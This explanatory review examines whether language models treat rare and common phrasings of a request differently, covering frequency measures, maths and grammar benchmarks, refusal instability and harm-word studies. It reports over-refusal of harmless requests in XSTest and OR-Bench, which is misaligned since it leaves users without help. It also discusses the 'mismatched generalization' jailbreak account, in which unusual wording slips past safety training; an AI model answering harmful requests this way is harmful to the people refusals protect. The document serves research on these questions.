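# Do language models treat rare and common phrasings of the same request differently?

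## What makes a phrasing rare and a request the same

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time, and such models power chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. People can make the same request in everyday words or in words that most readers see only a handful of times in their lives. Developers train assistants to decline harmful requests and answer honestly, but the training can cover only a small share of the wordings users will come up with. Whether it carries over to other wordings matters for testing and for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. If an assistant's behaviour depends on vocabulary, a developer who tests it in plain English learns little about how it handles unusual English.

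The harmless request "How do I get rid of the wasp nest in my shed?" can be written in rarer words as "How do I extirpate the vespiary in my shed?" To extirpate something is to root it out, and a vespiary is a wasp nest. The reply to the rarer version may reasonably be more formal and may explain "vespiary." But an assistant that helps with one version should help with the other and give the same information, including when wasps are least active and a warning about stings.

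Two wordings are paraphrases if competent readers judge that they mean the same thing. Rare words can make that hard to judge. "Extirpate" suggests destroying a wasp nest, while "get rid of" could also mean moving it, and a reader who doesn't know the word "vespiary" can't judge the pair at all. White and Arase (2026) met this problem in *FreqBLiMP*, a grammar test for language models that uses common, rare and very rare words. They asked three native speakers to pick the grammatical sentence from each of 720 pairs. On the constructions where models did worse with rare words, the speakers answered "cannot decide" 15.6% of the time when the words were common and 32.5% when they were very rare. Unknown words accounted for 1.8% of the undecided cases with common words and 53.8% with very rare words.

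Careless rewording can also change the question. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether models that grade other models' output give the same verdict when the grading instruction is reworded. In an earlier version of the test, which they withdrew, one rewording reversed the meaning of the answers, so even a consistent model would have looked inconsistent.

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the first and larger stage, the model learns to predict general text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using examples that are fewer and less varied than the pretraining text. Post-training can also cause over-refusal, where the assistant refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, it may refuse to answer a question about killing wasps because "kill" often appears in dangerous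 requests.

### Four senses of "rare"

In the simplest sense, a phrasing is rare when its words have low frequency, meaning they seldom occur in a large body of general text. "Vespiary" is rare in this sense regardless of the model.

A wording can also be rare in how a model splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Common words usually get one token each, while an uncommon word may be split into three or four. Splitting and low frequency tend to go together, but they can be separated. White and Arase compared sentences with the same number of tokens and found that models still made more grammatical errors on the ones with very rare words.

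Perplexity measures how unexpected a whole text is to a particular model. To compute it, one averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave each token based on the tokens before it, reverses the sign and exponentiates the result. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on context, so a rare word can be more expected than a common one. *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading* (Shain, 2024) gives the example of "beer", which is more expected than the rarer word "cauldron" after "She purchased a" but less expected after "She stirred the boiling". Perplexity also depends on word order. Shuffling the plain wasp question leaves the frequency of each word unchanged but makes the string very surprising.

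Finally, a phrasing may be common in general text but rare in post-training data. For instance, a grammatical form that is common in newspapers may rarely appear in the requests developers used to train models to refuse. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most developers do not publish their post-training data.

Researchers who study "unusual" wording have varied different things. Replacing a word with a synonym mostly changes word frequency, and often the number of tokens. Changing the grammatical form can keep the same vocabulary and still take a request outside what post-training covered. Translating a request into a language with little written text changes word frequency, token count, grammatical form and post-training coverage all at once, so a difference in refusals between English and such a language doesn't by itself show which of these caused it.

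### Measuring word and sentence frequency

van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues (2014), in *SUBTLEX-UK*, introduced the scale that most of this research uses. They counted about 201 million words of BBC television subtitles and proposed to express each word's frequency as a Zipf value, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf:

Zipf value = log10(occurrences per billion words)

One point on the scale is a tenfold difference in frequency. Van Heuven and colleagues separate rare from common words at a point between 3 and 4. Psychologists used to quote occurrences per million, which led them to treat one per million as the lowest frequency, even though about 80% of the different words in the subtitles were rarer than that.

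| Zipf value | Occurrences per million words | Examples from British subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | antifungal, proofread |
| 2 | 0.1 | doorkeeper, sunshade |
| 3 | 1 | dumpling, insatiable |
| 4 | 10 | dirt, muffin |
| 5 | 100 | bedroom, worse |
| 6 | 1,000 | day, work |
| 7 | 10,000 | the, you |

A request is more than one word, so researchers need a figure for the whole. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, use the geometric mean of the word frequencies, as part of their case that models do better on commoner wordings. For a sentence of K words with frequencies f1 to fK, they multiply the frequencies together and take the Kth root:

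sentence frequency = (f1 × f2 × … × fK)^(1/K)

The logarithm of a geometric mean is the ordinary mean of the logarithms, so if the frequencies are per billion words, the logarithm of the sentence frequency is the average Zipf value of the words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the common version of a request averages 5.5 and the rare version 4.2. The difference is 1.3, and 10 to the power 1.3 is about 20, so the rare version is about 20 times less frequent by this measure.

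That average ignores word order, so the shuffled wasp question scores the same as the original. Replacing a few common words with rare ones also changes it only slightly, especially in a long request. In a ten-word request, replacing two words at Zipf 5 with two at Zipf 2, each a thousand times rarer, lowers the average by only 0.6, a factor of four. Making one such replacement in a forty-word request lowers it by 0.075, a factor of about 1.2. Two experiments can therefore report very different changes in sentence frequency even when their replacement words are equally rare.

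Zipf values also depend on what was counted. Lu and colleagues and White and Arase both take theirs from wordfreq, a free software package. Its documentation on PyPI, the index of Python software, gives the English frequency of "cafe" as about 11.7 per million and that of "café" as 3.9, so the accent alone lowers the Zipf value by about half a point. Such lists don't record how often a word appeared in a given model's training data, but they seem to be a fair proxy. White and Arase found that every pretrained model they tested gave steadily lower probability to grammatical sentences as the Zipf values of their words fell.

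### What rare words do to human readers

Psychologists began studying rare words in the 1930s. They usually use the lexical decision task, in which participants press one of two buttons to indicate whether letters on a screen form a real word or a made-up one. Lim (2016), in *The Influence of Orthographic Neighborhood Density and Word Frequency*, gave 57 students in Singapore 160 four-letter words mixed with 160 made-up ones. The students recognized common words in 550 milliseconds on average, with 98% accuracy, and rare words in 671 milliseconds, with 88% accuracy.

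This is the word frequency effect, and it is among the strongest regularities in research on reading. Brysbaert, Mandera and Keuleers (2018), in *The word frequency effect in word processing*, report that frequency typically explains 30–40% of the variance in word recognition tasks. Much of that overlaps with other factors, since common words also tend to be shorter and learned earlier in life. Once researchers control for such factors, frequency alone explains some 5–10%. Replacing common words in a prompt with rare ones likewise tends to change other properties of the words along with their frequency.

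Not every rare word causes trouble. Brysbaert and colleagues point to "ladle", which people know well but seldom mention, and "unsweetened", which a reader can work out from its parts. *Recognition times for 62 thousand English words*, by Mandera, Keuleers and Brysbaert, lists other words, such as "toolbar" and "freefall", that are missing from most frequency counts but familiar to nearly everyone. Even in humans, whether rarity helps or hurts depends on the task. People find it harder to recall rare words from a list they have studied, but easier to tell them apart from words that were not on it.

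Language models also learn words by exposure, but the parallel with people is loose, mainly because models see far more text. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. At those totals, the child would have encountered a word at Zipf 2, which occurs once in ten million words, about ten times, and the model about 1.5 million times. A word that is rare for a person may therefore be familiar to a model. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that stronger models assign rare words higher probabilities than weaker models do, and that estimates based on their predictions are too low for the time people spend reading those words.

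The effects of frequency on people and models may also differ in kind. Shain analysed more than 2.2 million data points from six reading datasets and found that rarer words slow readers down even after accounting for predictability. This would fit a separate process of retrieving words from memory that takes longer for rare words. *Prediction in reading*, a review, describes the relation between frequency and predictability as still unclear. If Shain is right, training a model to predict text need not produce a counterpart to this separate effect. Also, a lexical decision takes half a second and concerns one word, whereas the question about assistants is how they respond to a request they have mostly read correctly.

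### Invariance and a model's disagreement with itself

A model is invariant to wording if it gives the same distribution of responses to every wording of the same request. The responses can be refusals and answers, true and false statements, or verdicts on a moral dilemma. The definition uses distributions because an assistant normally draws its responses at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next.

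Suppose an assistant refuses a request with probability p, and someone asks it twice in identical words. The chance that it refuses once and answers once is 2p(1−p), which is 18% for p = 0.9 and 50% for p = 0.5. A researcher who asked each request once in common words and once in rare words, and found that half the pairs disagreed, might have measured only random variation in the assistant's responses.

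The same model can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models at 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the response. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full one. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 tries, with no change of wording. These percentages can make refusals look less stable than they are, because even an assistant that refuses 99% of the time will fail to refuse at least once in 20 tries about 18% of the time. The instability was also mostly in borderline cases. For one model, 89% of copyright-related prompts were unstable by Larsen's threshold, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were.

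*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) recommends removing the randomness with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. It scores each question by the share of its paraphrases that produce the most common answer, so four matching answers out of five give a score of 0.8. Greedy decoding removes most of the noise, but Larsen found that 5–12% of prompts still changed label between seeds at temperature zero, which Larsen attributes to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent labelling. The larger drawback is that greedy decoding hides how close a decision was. In the simple case where the first token determines whether the model refuses, the greedy response stays the same if the chance of refusal falls from 95% to 55%, but switches from refusing to answering if it falls from 51% to 49%.

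It is safer to sample many responses to each wording and compare refusal rates than to compare one response to each. Comparing single responses gives the flip rate, the share of paraphrase pairs on which the decision differs. If the assistant refuses the common wording with probability p and the rare wording with probability q, the expected flip rate is p(1−q) + q(1−p). This exceeds the average rate at which two responses to the same wording disagree by exactly (p−q)². With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the flip rate is 34% and the average self-disagreement is 30%, a gap of 4 points, although refusals fall by 20 points. The flip rate can therefore be high even when both wordings are refused equally often, and it rises only slightly when refusal rates differ. It also doesn't show which wording is refused more often.

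Bellibatlu and colleagues had each of 25 models grade every item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. To separate the effect of rewording from ordinary inconsistency, they subtracted the agreement between repeats from the agreement between wordings. They did not interpret results where a model agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, because an erratic model's agreement is already so low that rewording can't reduce it much, which can make the model look more stable than it is. Rewording still lowered agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the threshold they had set for practical importance.

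Removing the model's own noise does not show which feature of the new wording changed the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender as it was, the answer changed on 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. Their explanation is that every edit to the attribute of interest also changes the particular words, grammar and token statistics that express it.

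Yang and colleagues therefore compare each targeted edit with a neutral paraphrase that changes about as many tokens. They also compare the model's probabilities for each answer, which can reveal a shift from 95% to 85% that a flip rate would miss. The method still revealed a clear gender bias when a model had to guess people's occupations from short biographies. For the wasp question, the natural comparison would be a second version in words as common as the first. If "How do I remove the wasp nest in my shed?" changed the response as often as the vespiary version did, there would be no extra effect to attribute to rare wording.

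### Four predictions about refusals

The best-known account of why rare wording might matter predicts fewer refusals of harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) named it "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers a wider range of text than safety training does, so a model can competently handle some inputs that its safety training never covered. If rare words fall in that gap, the model should answer harmful requests more often, and answer them well, while harmless requests should be unaffected. *Jailbroken* studied GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and most of the inputs that supported the account were much further from ordinary prose than a rare synonym is. The account is a good reason to look for an effect of word frequency, but the paper's experiments did not isolate one.

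Refusals could also fall because the model fails to connect the rare words with the harm. The refusal rate alone cannot distinguish this from mismatched generalization, but the model's answers can. A model that has lost the meaning should give vague or irrelevant answers, and it should also have trouble with the same words in harmless questions. The results of White and Arase suggest that widespread confusion is unlikely. The accuracy of their seven pretrained models on the standard version of the test was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones. Accuracy fell much more where the right choice depended on knowing one particular word. When they asked models directly whether sentences were acceptable, accuracy fell by 15 points on one set of passive sentences, where the model had to know which verbs take an object. One would therefore expect a model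 to miss the harm in a request when that harm depends on a single obscure noun.

Rare wording could just as conceivably raise refusals. If developers put disguised harmful requests into post-training, a model may have learned to treat odd vocabulary as a warning sign. Testing harmless requests would reveal this, because the model would also refuse the person with the vespiary. Larsen offers slight evidence that surface features matter. Prompts with plainly sensitive words drew slightly more consistent decisions, and average word length was among the best predictors of which prompts were unstable. Larsen presents these as exploratory correlations, and longer words differ from shorter ones in more than frequency.

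Rare wording may also make no difference. This prediction takes the most data to support, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. If rare words lower refusals for some requests and raise them for others, the average difference can also be near zero even though individual users are treated quite differently. Experiments that report each request separately, with harmful and harmless ones side by side, can distinguish these opposing effects from no effect.

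## Solving the same problem in common and in rare words

Rare wording could change a model's refusals simply because the model understands the request less well. Poorer understanding is easiest to detect on tasks with a right answer. Lu and colleagues looked for it on such tasks in Adam's Law, which came out in April 2026 and appeared at ACL, a major conference on language technology. They reasoned that models should handle common wordings better because they have seen them more often in pretraining. They recommend using the most frequent paraphrase in both prompts and training examples.

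### Twenty paraphrases of each problem

Lu and colleagues started with the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each problem ten times in "less common, more complex words" and ten times in "more common, simpler words". Of the 20 versions, they kept those with the lowest and highest sentence frequency. Three annotators with degrees related to English linguistics compared both with the original, and a problem was kept only if all three were sure that the meaning was the same. This left 738 pairs. Lu and colleagues also built paired sets for translation, commonsense questions and tool calling, in which a model has to pick the right software function for a request.

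Every model they tested on maths, commonsense questions and tool calling did better with the common wordings:

| Task | Model | Rare wording | Common wording | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55% | 71.54% | 8.0 |
| Grade-school maths | GPT-4o-mini | 60.70% | 68.70% | 8.0 |
| Grade-school maths | Llama-3.3-70B | 80.49% | 88.75% | 8.3 |
| Commonsense questions | DeepSeek-V3 | 70.43% | 72.35% | 1.9 |
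| Commonsense questions | GPT-4o-mini | 67.47% | 69.74% | 2.3 |
| Commonsense questions | Llama-3.3-70B | 75.30% | 77.04% | 1.7 |
| Choosing a tool | DeepSeek-V3 | 61.40% | 64.04% | 2.6 |
| Choosing a tool | GPT-4o-mini | 60.53% | 66.67% | 6.1 |
| Choosing a tool | Qwen2.5-14B | 63.16% | 66.67% | 3.5 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini each solved 59 more maths problems in common words than in rare ones, and Llama solved 61 more. These differences are too large to be due to chance. Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model solved the rare version of a problem, it solved the common one too. This is unusually consistent, because even with a 1% chance of failing a problem it can normally solve, DeepSeek-V3 should have failed the common versions of about five of the 469 problems it solved in rare words.

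The other gains are smaller and rest on less data: 10 to 13 of 575 commonsense questions and 3 to 7 of 114 tool-calling requests. When Lu and colleagues counted only the cases where the model also used the tool correctly, the tool-calling gain was 1 to 6 requests.

The researchers had models translate 526 English sentences, each in a common and a rare wording, into 100 languages. They scored the results partly with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human reference translation. Common wording raised DeepSeek-V3's score in 99 of the languages and GPT-4o-mini's in 95. DeepSeek-V3's score for Danish rose from 12.6 to 21.0 out of 100.

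### What else changed with the words

Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to use words that were both less common and more complex, so the two versions of each problem differ in more than frequency. On the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade a text suits from the length of its words and sentences, the rare maths problems averaged grade 6.4 and the common ones 4.4. Both versions had about 25 words, so much of that difference may only reflect longer words, but the rare versions also had slightly more deeply nested grammar. The experiment compares two versions of the same problem, and the rare version was on average harder to read. Lu and colleagues argue that frequency and complexity are separate because the two barely correlate across their data, but that doesn't remove the difference between the paired versions.

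A rare word can also be vaguer than the word it replaces. In an invented example, "half of the remaining eggs" might become "a moiety of the residual eggs". "Moiety" can mean either a half or a part, so someone who sees only the rare version may be unable to work out the answer. The annotators could have used the original beside it to tell which sense was intended, but the model saw only the rare version. Asking annotators to solve the rare version without seeing the original would have been a stricter check.

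In some of the published translation examples, the rare version changes the meaning. In one, "severe child abuse or trauma" becomes "intense child exploitation or mental harm". Exploitation differs from abuse, and trauma can be physical. Even a perfect translation of the rare version would therefore differ from the reference.

Even when a rare version keeps the meaning, its translation can score lower because the human references are translations of the original sentences, which mostly use ordinary words. In another example, about the film *La La Land*, "two songs from the movie" becomes "two musical selections from the cinematic production". The Serbian output keeps the stiff phrasing of the rare version, as a careful human translator might, and loses points because the reference uses the plain Serbian words for songs and film. Lu and colleagues checked whether sentence structure was responsible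 for the gap. Among 144 pairs with equally nested grammar, the common versions still scored 20.8 on BLEU against 16.0 for the rare ones, but this check doesn't remove the mismatch with the reference. COMET, a trained scoring model that relies less on exact wording, also gave common wording higher scores in all 37 languages for DeepSeek-V3 and 36 for GPT-4o-mini, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

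The annotators' filter removed 44% of the maths problems. This presumably excluded many of the worst paraphrases, which makes the comparison fairer. It probably also favoured short, simple problems, because each additional phrase is another chance for a paraphrase to go wrong. The 8-point gap therefore applies to problems that can be heavily reworded without error, and it could be larger or smaller for the rest. The paper also leaves unclear how much rarer the rare versions were, because its table of frequencies seems to be mislabelled. The maths and translation headings seem to be swapped, and for the 738 maths pairs the column marked as high-frequency mostly holds the lower values.

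### Scores that are too low

Oddly, the models did badly even on the common versions. Lu and colleagues also tested Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models in seven sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Accuracy rose with size up to the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 59.5% on rare wordings and 67.1% on common ones. It then stalled, and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 61.0% and 68.6%. Yet the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives a score of 93.2% on the original GSM8K problems for the 72-billion-parameter model of the previous generation, Qwen2. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 75.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems.

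Damaged paraphrases could explain part of this, but not most of it. Llama solved 655 of the 738 problems in common words, so at least that many were solvable as worded. Qwen2.5-72B solved about 506, so it failed at least about 150 problems that Llama got right in the same words. Something in the test setup probably lowered its score. For example, the program that marks answers might have missed correct ones in an unexpected format, or the prompt might have discouraged working step by step. The same problem could also have affected the comparison between wordings. A model that replies to an ornate question in an ornate style could lose marks for its format even when its arithmetic is right.

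Lu and colleagues suggest that common wording improves the reasoning itself. They compared the models' written reasoning with reference solutions using ROUGE, a measure of shared words, and found scores of 0.31 for common wordings and 0.175 for rare ones. But ROUGE has the same weakness as BLEU, because reasoning that repeats the question's rare words will share fewer words with a plainly written solution even if every step is correct.

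The models in the maths test all date from 2024, and there seems to be no published rerun on the stronger models of 2026. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the gap was 4 to 5 points for the three smallest models and 7 to 9 points for the four largest, so size alone did not close it. This is weak evidence about newer models because the scores are so strange. If a current model solves nearly every common version, it can show a gap only by failing on rare ones. Someone would then have to read those failures to see whether the model or the paraphrase was at fault.

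My reading of the evidence would be too generous if it treated 8 points as the effect of word frequency.

Rewriting a problem in rarer, more complex words made these models fail more often, but the experiment does not show how much of the increase was due to rarity.

### Earlier studies of prompts

The idea that familiar wording works better is older than Adam's Law. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) studied why similar instructions can give very different results. Meta's OPT-175B sorted news articles by topic correctly 40.9% of the time with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" The researchers first searched OPT's training data for 108 such prompts, but only 9 appeared there word for word, so they used perplexity as a stand-in for familiarity.

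In one study, researchers wrote a few prompts by hand for each task, expanded them to about 100 or more through paraphrasing and back-translation, and measured each prompt's average perplexity over 1,000 examples. Prompts with lower perplexity tended to perform better. On the news task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77 for OPT-175B, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. But for film reviews, prompts with higher perplexity gave the right label a higher probability.

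Choosing the three prompts with the lowest perplexity beat the handwritten prompts by only 1.8 points on average for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom, another large model. Individual results ranged from a gain of 10.2 points to a loss of 12.5. The prompts also differed in ways other than familiarity. In a word translation task, prompts that put quotation marks around the word had lower perplexity and worked better. Among those prompts, the correlation between perplexity and performance was weaker but did not disappear.

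In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) wrote 550 prompts by hand, in parallel sets meant to vary one thing at a time: tense, mood, voice, modal verb or a single synonym. They tested the prompts on five models and six datasets and found no reliable link between accuracy and either perplexity or word frequency. On one dataset about what a text implies, higher perplexity went with higher accuracy for LLaMA-30B (correlation 0.46) but with lower accuracy for OPT-30B (−0.59).

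Models sometimes did better with the rarer synonym. Replacing "movie review" with "movie commentary" in the instruction raised the accuracy of OPT-IML-30B, a version of OPT trained to follow instructions, from 88.8% to 93.1% on one set of film reviews. The same change lowered the accuracy of the ordinary OPT-30B from 80.8% to 64.3% on another set. "Commentary" isn't quite a synonym of "review", so a change in meaning may explain part of these differences.

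These results contradict Adam's Law less directly than they may seem to, because the studies reworded different parts of the prompt. Gonen and colleagues and Leidinger and colleagues mostly changed the instruction and left the film review or news article as it was, while Lu and colleagues reworded the problem itself. A model can often guess the task from the list of possible answers, but it has to understand the problem to work out how many eggs are left. Still, if rare wording were harmful in itself, one would expect the controlled synonym swaps to consistently lower performance, and they don't.

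### Grammar in three bands of frequency

White and Arase controlled word frequency better in FreqBLiMP, which extends the older test BLiMP. BLiMP covers 67 grammatical contrasts, such as agreement between a noun and its verb. Each item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. White and Arase generated 1,000 new pairs for every contrast in each of three frequency bands, with Zipf values of 3.5–5.5, 2.4–3.2 and 1.2–2.2. They changed only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and kept names and small words such as "the" and "by" the same.

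One contrast is between verbs that can form a passive and verbs that can't. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. A pair from the common band is "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene" and "Andrea isn't responded by Irene". A pair from the rarest band is "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" and the same sentence with "lolled" instead of "lugged".

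Going from the most to the least frequent words lowered the average log probability per word by 2.58. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, each word became about 13 times less probable on average. Yet accuracy fell only slightly between the common and the rarest band. Qwen2.5-7B lost the least, from 78.1% to 77.5%, and Gemma-4-31B, a Google model from 2026, lost the most, from 78.6% to 76.0%. The newest models in the test were therefore no more robust than the older ones.

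Accuracy can stay high with rare words because it depends on the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities. In an invented example, a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair written with common words a log probability of −40 and the ungrammatical one −43. Replacing the common words with rare ones might lower these to −66 and −69. Both sentences are far less likely, but the model still prefers the grammatical one by 3. White and Arase found nearly this pattern, with an average preference of 2.70 in the common band and 2.62 in the rarest.

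The models also handled word combinations that were probably rare in their training data. White and Arase checked pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, against a large collection of American English. In the common band, 17.7% of the pairs never occurred in the collection, compared with 86.3% in the rarest band.

The average loss is small, but some losses are large, mostly where the model has to know a particular word. When White and Arase asked models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, accuracy fell by 17.9 points on a contrast that often depends on whether a noun refers to a man or a woman. In one item, the model has to know that a "bhikkhuni", a Buddhist nun, is female to decide what "herself" can refer to. Accuracy fell by 14.4 points where the model had to know whether a verb can drop its object. Rare words helped elsewhere, and accuracy on one kind of agreement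 rose by 5 points. Rarer words create fewer ambiguities than common words, which often have several uses, as in "the man bags", which can look like a noun phrase or the start of a sentence.

Some of the losses came from the test itself. In the contrasts where models had done worse with rarer words, human judges who made a choice picked the intended sentence 97.7% of the time in the common band and 87.7% in the rarest. Restricting the test to sentences that at least two of three judges had marked as intended cut the models' loss by about a third, from 6.7 to 4.2 points. Adam's Law did not check its maths paraphrases this way, by having people work from the rare version alone.

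*LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports a much sharper decline from frequent to rare words than FreqBLiMP does. It measures rarity by how often a word appears in the model's training text, and it was designed to test how well models learn words that seldom appear there. The words in FreqBLiMP's rarest band are rare in English, but they probably still appear often in a large model's training text, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

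### Expectation and understanding

Lu and colleagues support their law with a mathematical argument, but it concerns only how expected a sentence is. They start from a sentence's average loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, and split it into three parts:

average loss = −ln(sentence frequency) + model error + effect of context

Model error is the error in the model's estimate of the tokens' overall frequency, and the last term is how much the surrounding text makes the tokens more or less surprising. If one paraphrase is 20 times less frequent than another, its first term is higher by ln 20, or about 3, so it is less expected unless the other two terms offset this. Whether the model will answer correctly has to be tested on tasks, and FreqBLiMP shows that accuracy can fall only slightly when text becomes much less expected.

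Post-training widens the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to bare sentences and its ability to judge them. When White and Arase compared the probabilities from the instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B, it favored the grammatical sentence only 58.9% of the time. When they asked it whether the sentences were acceptable, it scored 88.3%. This matters for assistants because a refusal is a response to a request, and the request's perplexity can't show whether the model understood it.

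Success on FreqBLiMP also doesn't prove that a model has learned what the words mean, because it can reject "these dealership" just by detecting the missing "s".

### Using words without being able to define them

A model can even write a rare word fluently after losing the word's meaning. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, found this in quantized models, which store their parameters with less precision so that they fit on ordinary computers. The most heavily compressed versions used about 2.6 bits per parameter instead of 16. Singh and colleagues tested 27 small and medium-sized models on 429 rare words, with a median Zipf value of 2.34. They asked each model to write three sentences using each word and, separately, to define it in one sentence.

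Before compression, Granite-4.0-H-1B, a small IBM model, defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterwards, it replied that "dirge" was not a recognized English word and might be a misspelling of "dire", but it still wrote sentences such as "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Across all the words, the share of outputs that included the requested word fell only from 91% to 89%, while the share of correct definitions fell from 84% to 48%.

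The first figure comes from an easy test, since the prompt supplied the word and Singh and colleagues checked only that it appeared. To find out whether definitions are harder for any word, they repeated the task with 100 common words. Granite lost 12% of its correct definitions for common words and 44% for rare words. The loss was larger for rare words in all eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and significantly larger in six.

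Most models above about 3 billion parameters kept nearly all their definitions, and the milder compression that many people use by default did not measurably damage models with 1 billion or more. The large assistants that most people use are therefore unlikely to have lost the definition of "dirge". The experiment shows that fluent use of a word is weak evidence of understanding it, at least in small models.

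Perplexity would not have revealed the problem either. Compression raised perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text by similar amounts, 47.6% for Granite and 44.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, but Granite lost 43.6% of its definitions and Qwen lost only 3.6%.

An experiment on refusals therefore needs a separate test of comprehension. Asking the model in a fresh conversation what the request means would help to distinguish confusion from a change in its willingness to answer. The answers also need careful marking. Singh and colleagues scored definitions against lists of accepted synonyms. When another model reviewed the results for the smallest models in their uncompressed form, it judged 64% of the rejected definitions correct.

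## Refusals when one word is replaced by a synonym

"Kill" is an everyday verb, so rarity can't explain why a model would refuse the question about killing wasps. An experiment that replaces one word with another may therefore change both how common the wording is and how strongly it is associated with harm.

### Harmless requests in alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. It also contains 200 harmful questions, made by small edits to the harmless ones, to catch models that answer everything. Llama 2, run with the standing instructions Meta originally supplied, refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 21.6% in part. GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright and 2% in part.

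Röttger and colleagues suspect that "lexical overfitting" causes these refusals. If "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, a model could have learned to refuse requests containing the word regardless of what the sentence means. They couldn't check this for Llama 2 because Meta had not published the training data.

Newer models soon did well on XSTest. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B properly answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions, and they built a much larger test. They used Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, to write harmful prompts and then rewrite each one as five harmless prompts that other models might refuse. Three models voted on which of these were safe. The resulting test has 80,000 prompts, including a subset called Hard-1K of about 1,300 that several leading models refused. Across 32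 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of Hard-1K, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

Some of the Hard-1K prompts may deserve refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the panel are harmful, which would be about 1,400 of the 80,000. Hard-1K probably contains a larger share of these, because its prompts were chosen for being ones that models refuse.

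Neither test compares a harmless request with a version that differs only in the alarming word, so a refusal could come from the word or the topic.

### One direction for many harm words

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested how replacing one word with a synonym affects refusals in eight open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Five belong to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, and the others are small models from Meta, Google and Microsoft. The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt and had another model label each one. A response that refuses and then answers counts as a refusal.

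The first test used 130 harmful prompts that all eight models sometimes answered. Adding one harm-related word, unrelated to the request, to the end of a prompt raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

To see what these words do inside a model, Zhang and colleagues looked at its hidden state, the long list of numbers with which the model represents what it has read so far. They recorded the state just before the response begins. They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each consisting of a harm word and a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For every prompt p and pair w, they appended each word in turn and subtracted one state from the other:

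D(p,w) = state with the harm word − state with the neutral word

The subtraction removes whatever the two versions share, including the effect of having a stray word at the end. The researchers then split each of the 2,304 differences into four parts:

D(p,w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p,w)

μ is the average of all the differences, A(p) is the part specific to the prompt, B(w) is the part specific to the word pair, and I(p,w) is the remainder. Different harm words move the model's state in largely the same direction. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model studied most closely, μ made up 30% of the total squared size of the differences and B(w) only 15%. If every harm word affected the model in its own way, B(w) would be large and μ small.

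That direction could still be specific to the 24 pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore recalculated μ without some of the prompts and words, then tested it on the omitted ones. In 95% of these new combinations, the harm word moved the state along μ in the expected direction. Larger movements tended to go with larger rises in refusal.

Adding 1.5 times μ directly to the state, with no harm word in the prompt, raised refusals by 4 to 39 points across the eight models. Random directions of the same length changed refusals by at most 2 points. The direction therefore causally influences refusals.

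### Scoring 71,583 words

With the direction in hand, Zhang and colleagues could score any word. They appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refuses, and measured how far the word moved the state along μ:

score(w) = average movement along μ when w is appended ÷ standard deviation across Hard-1K

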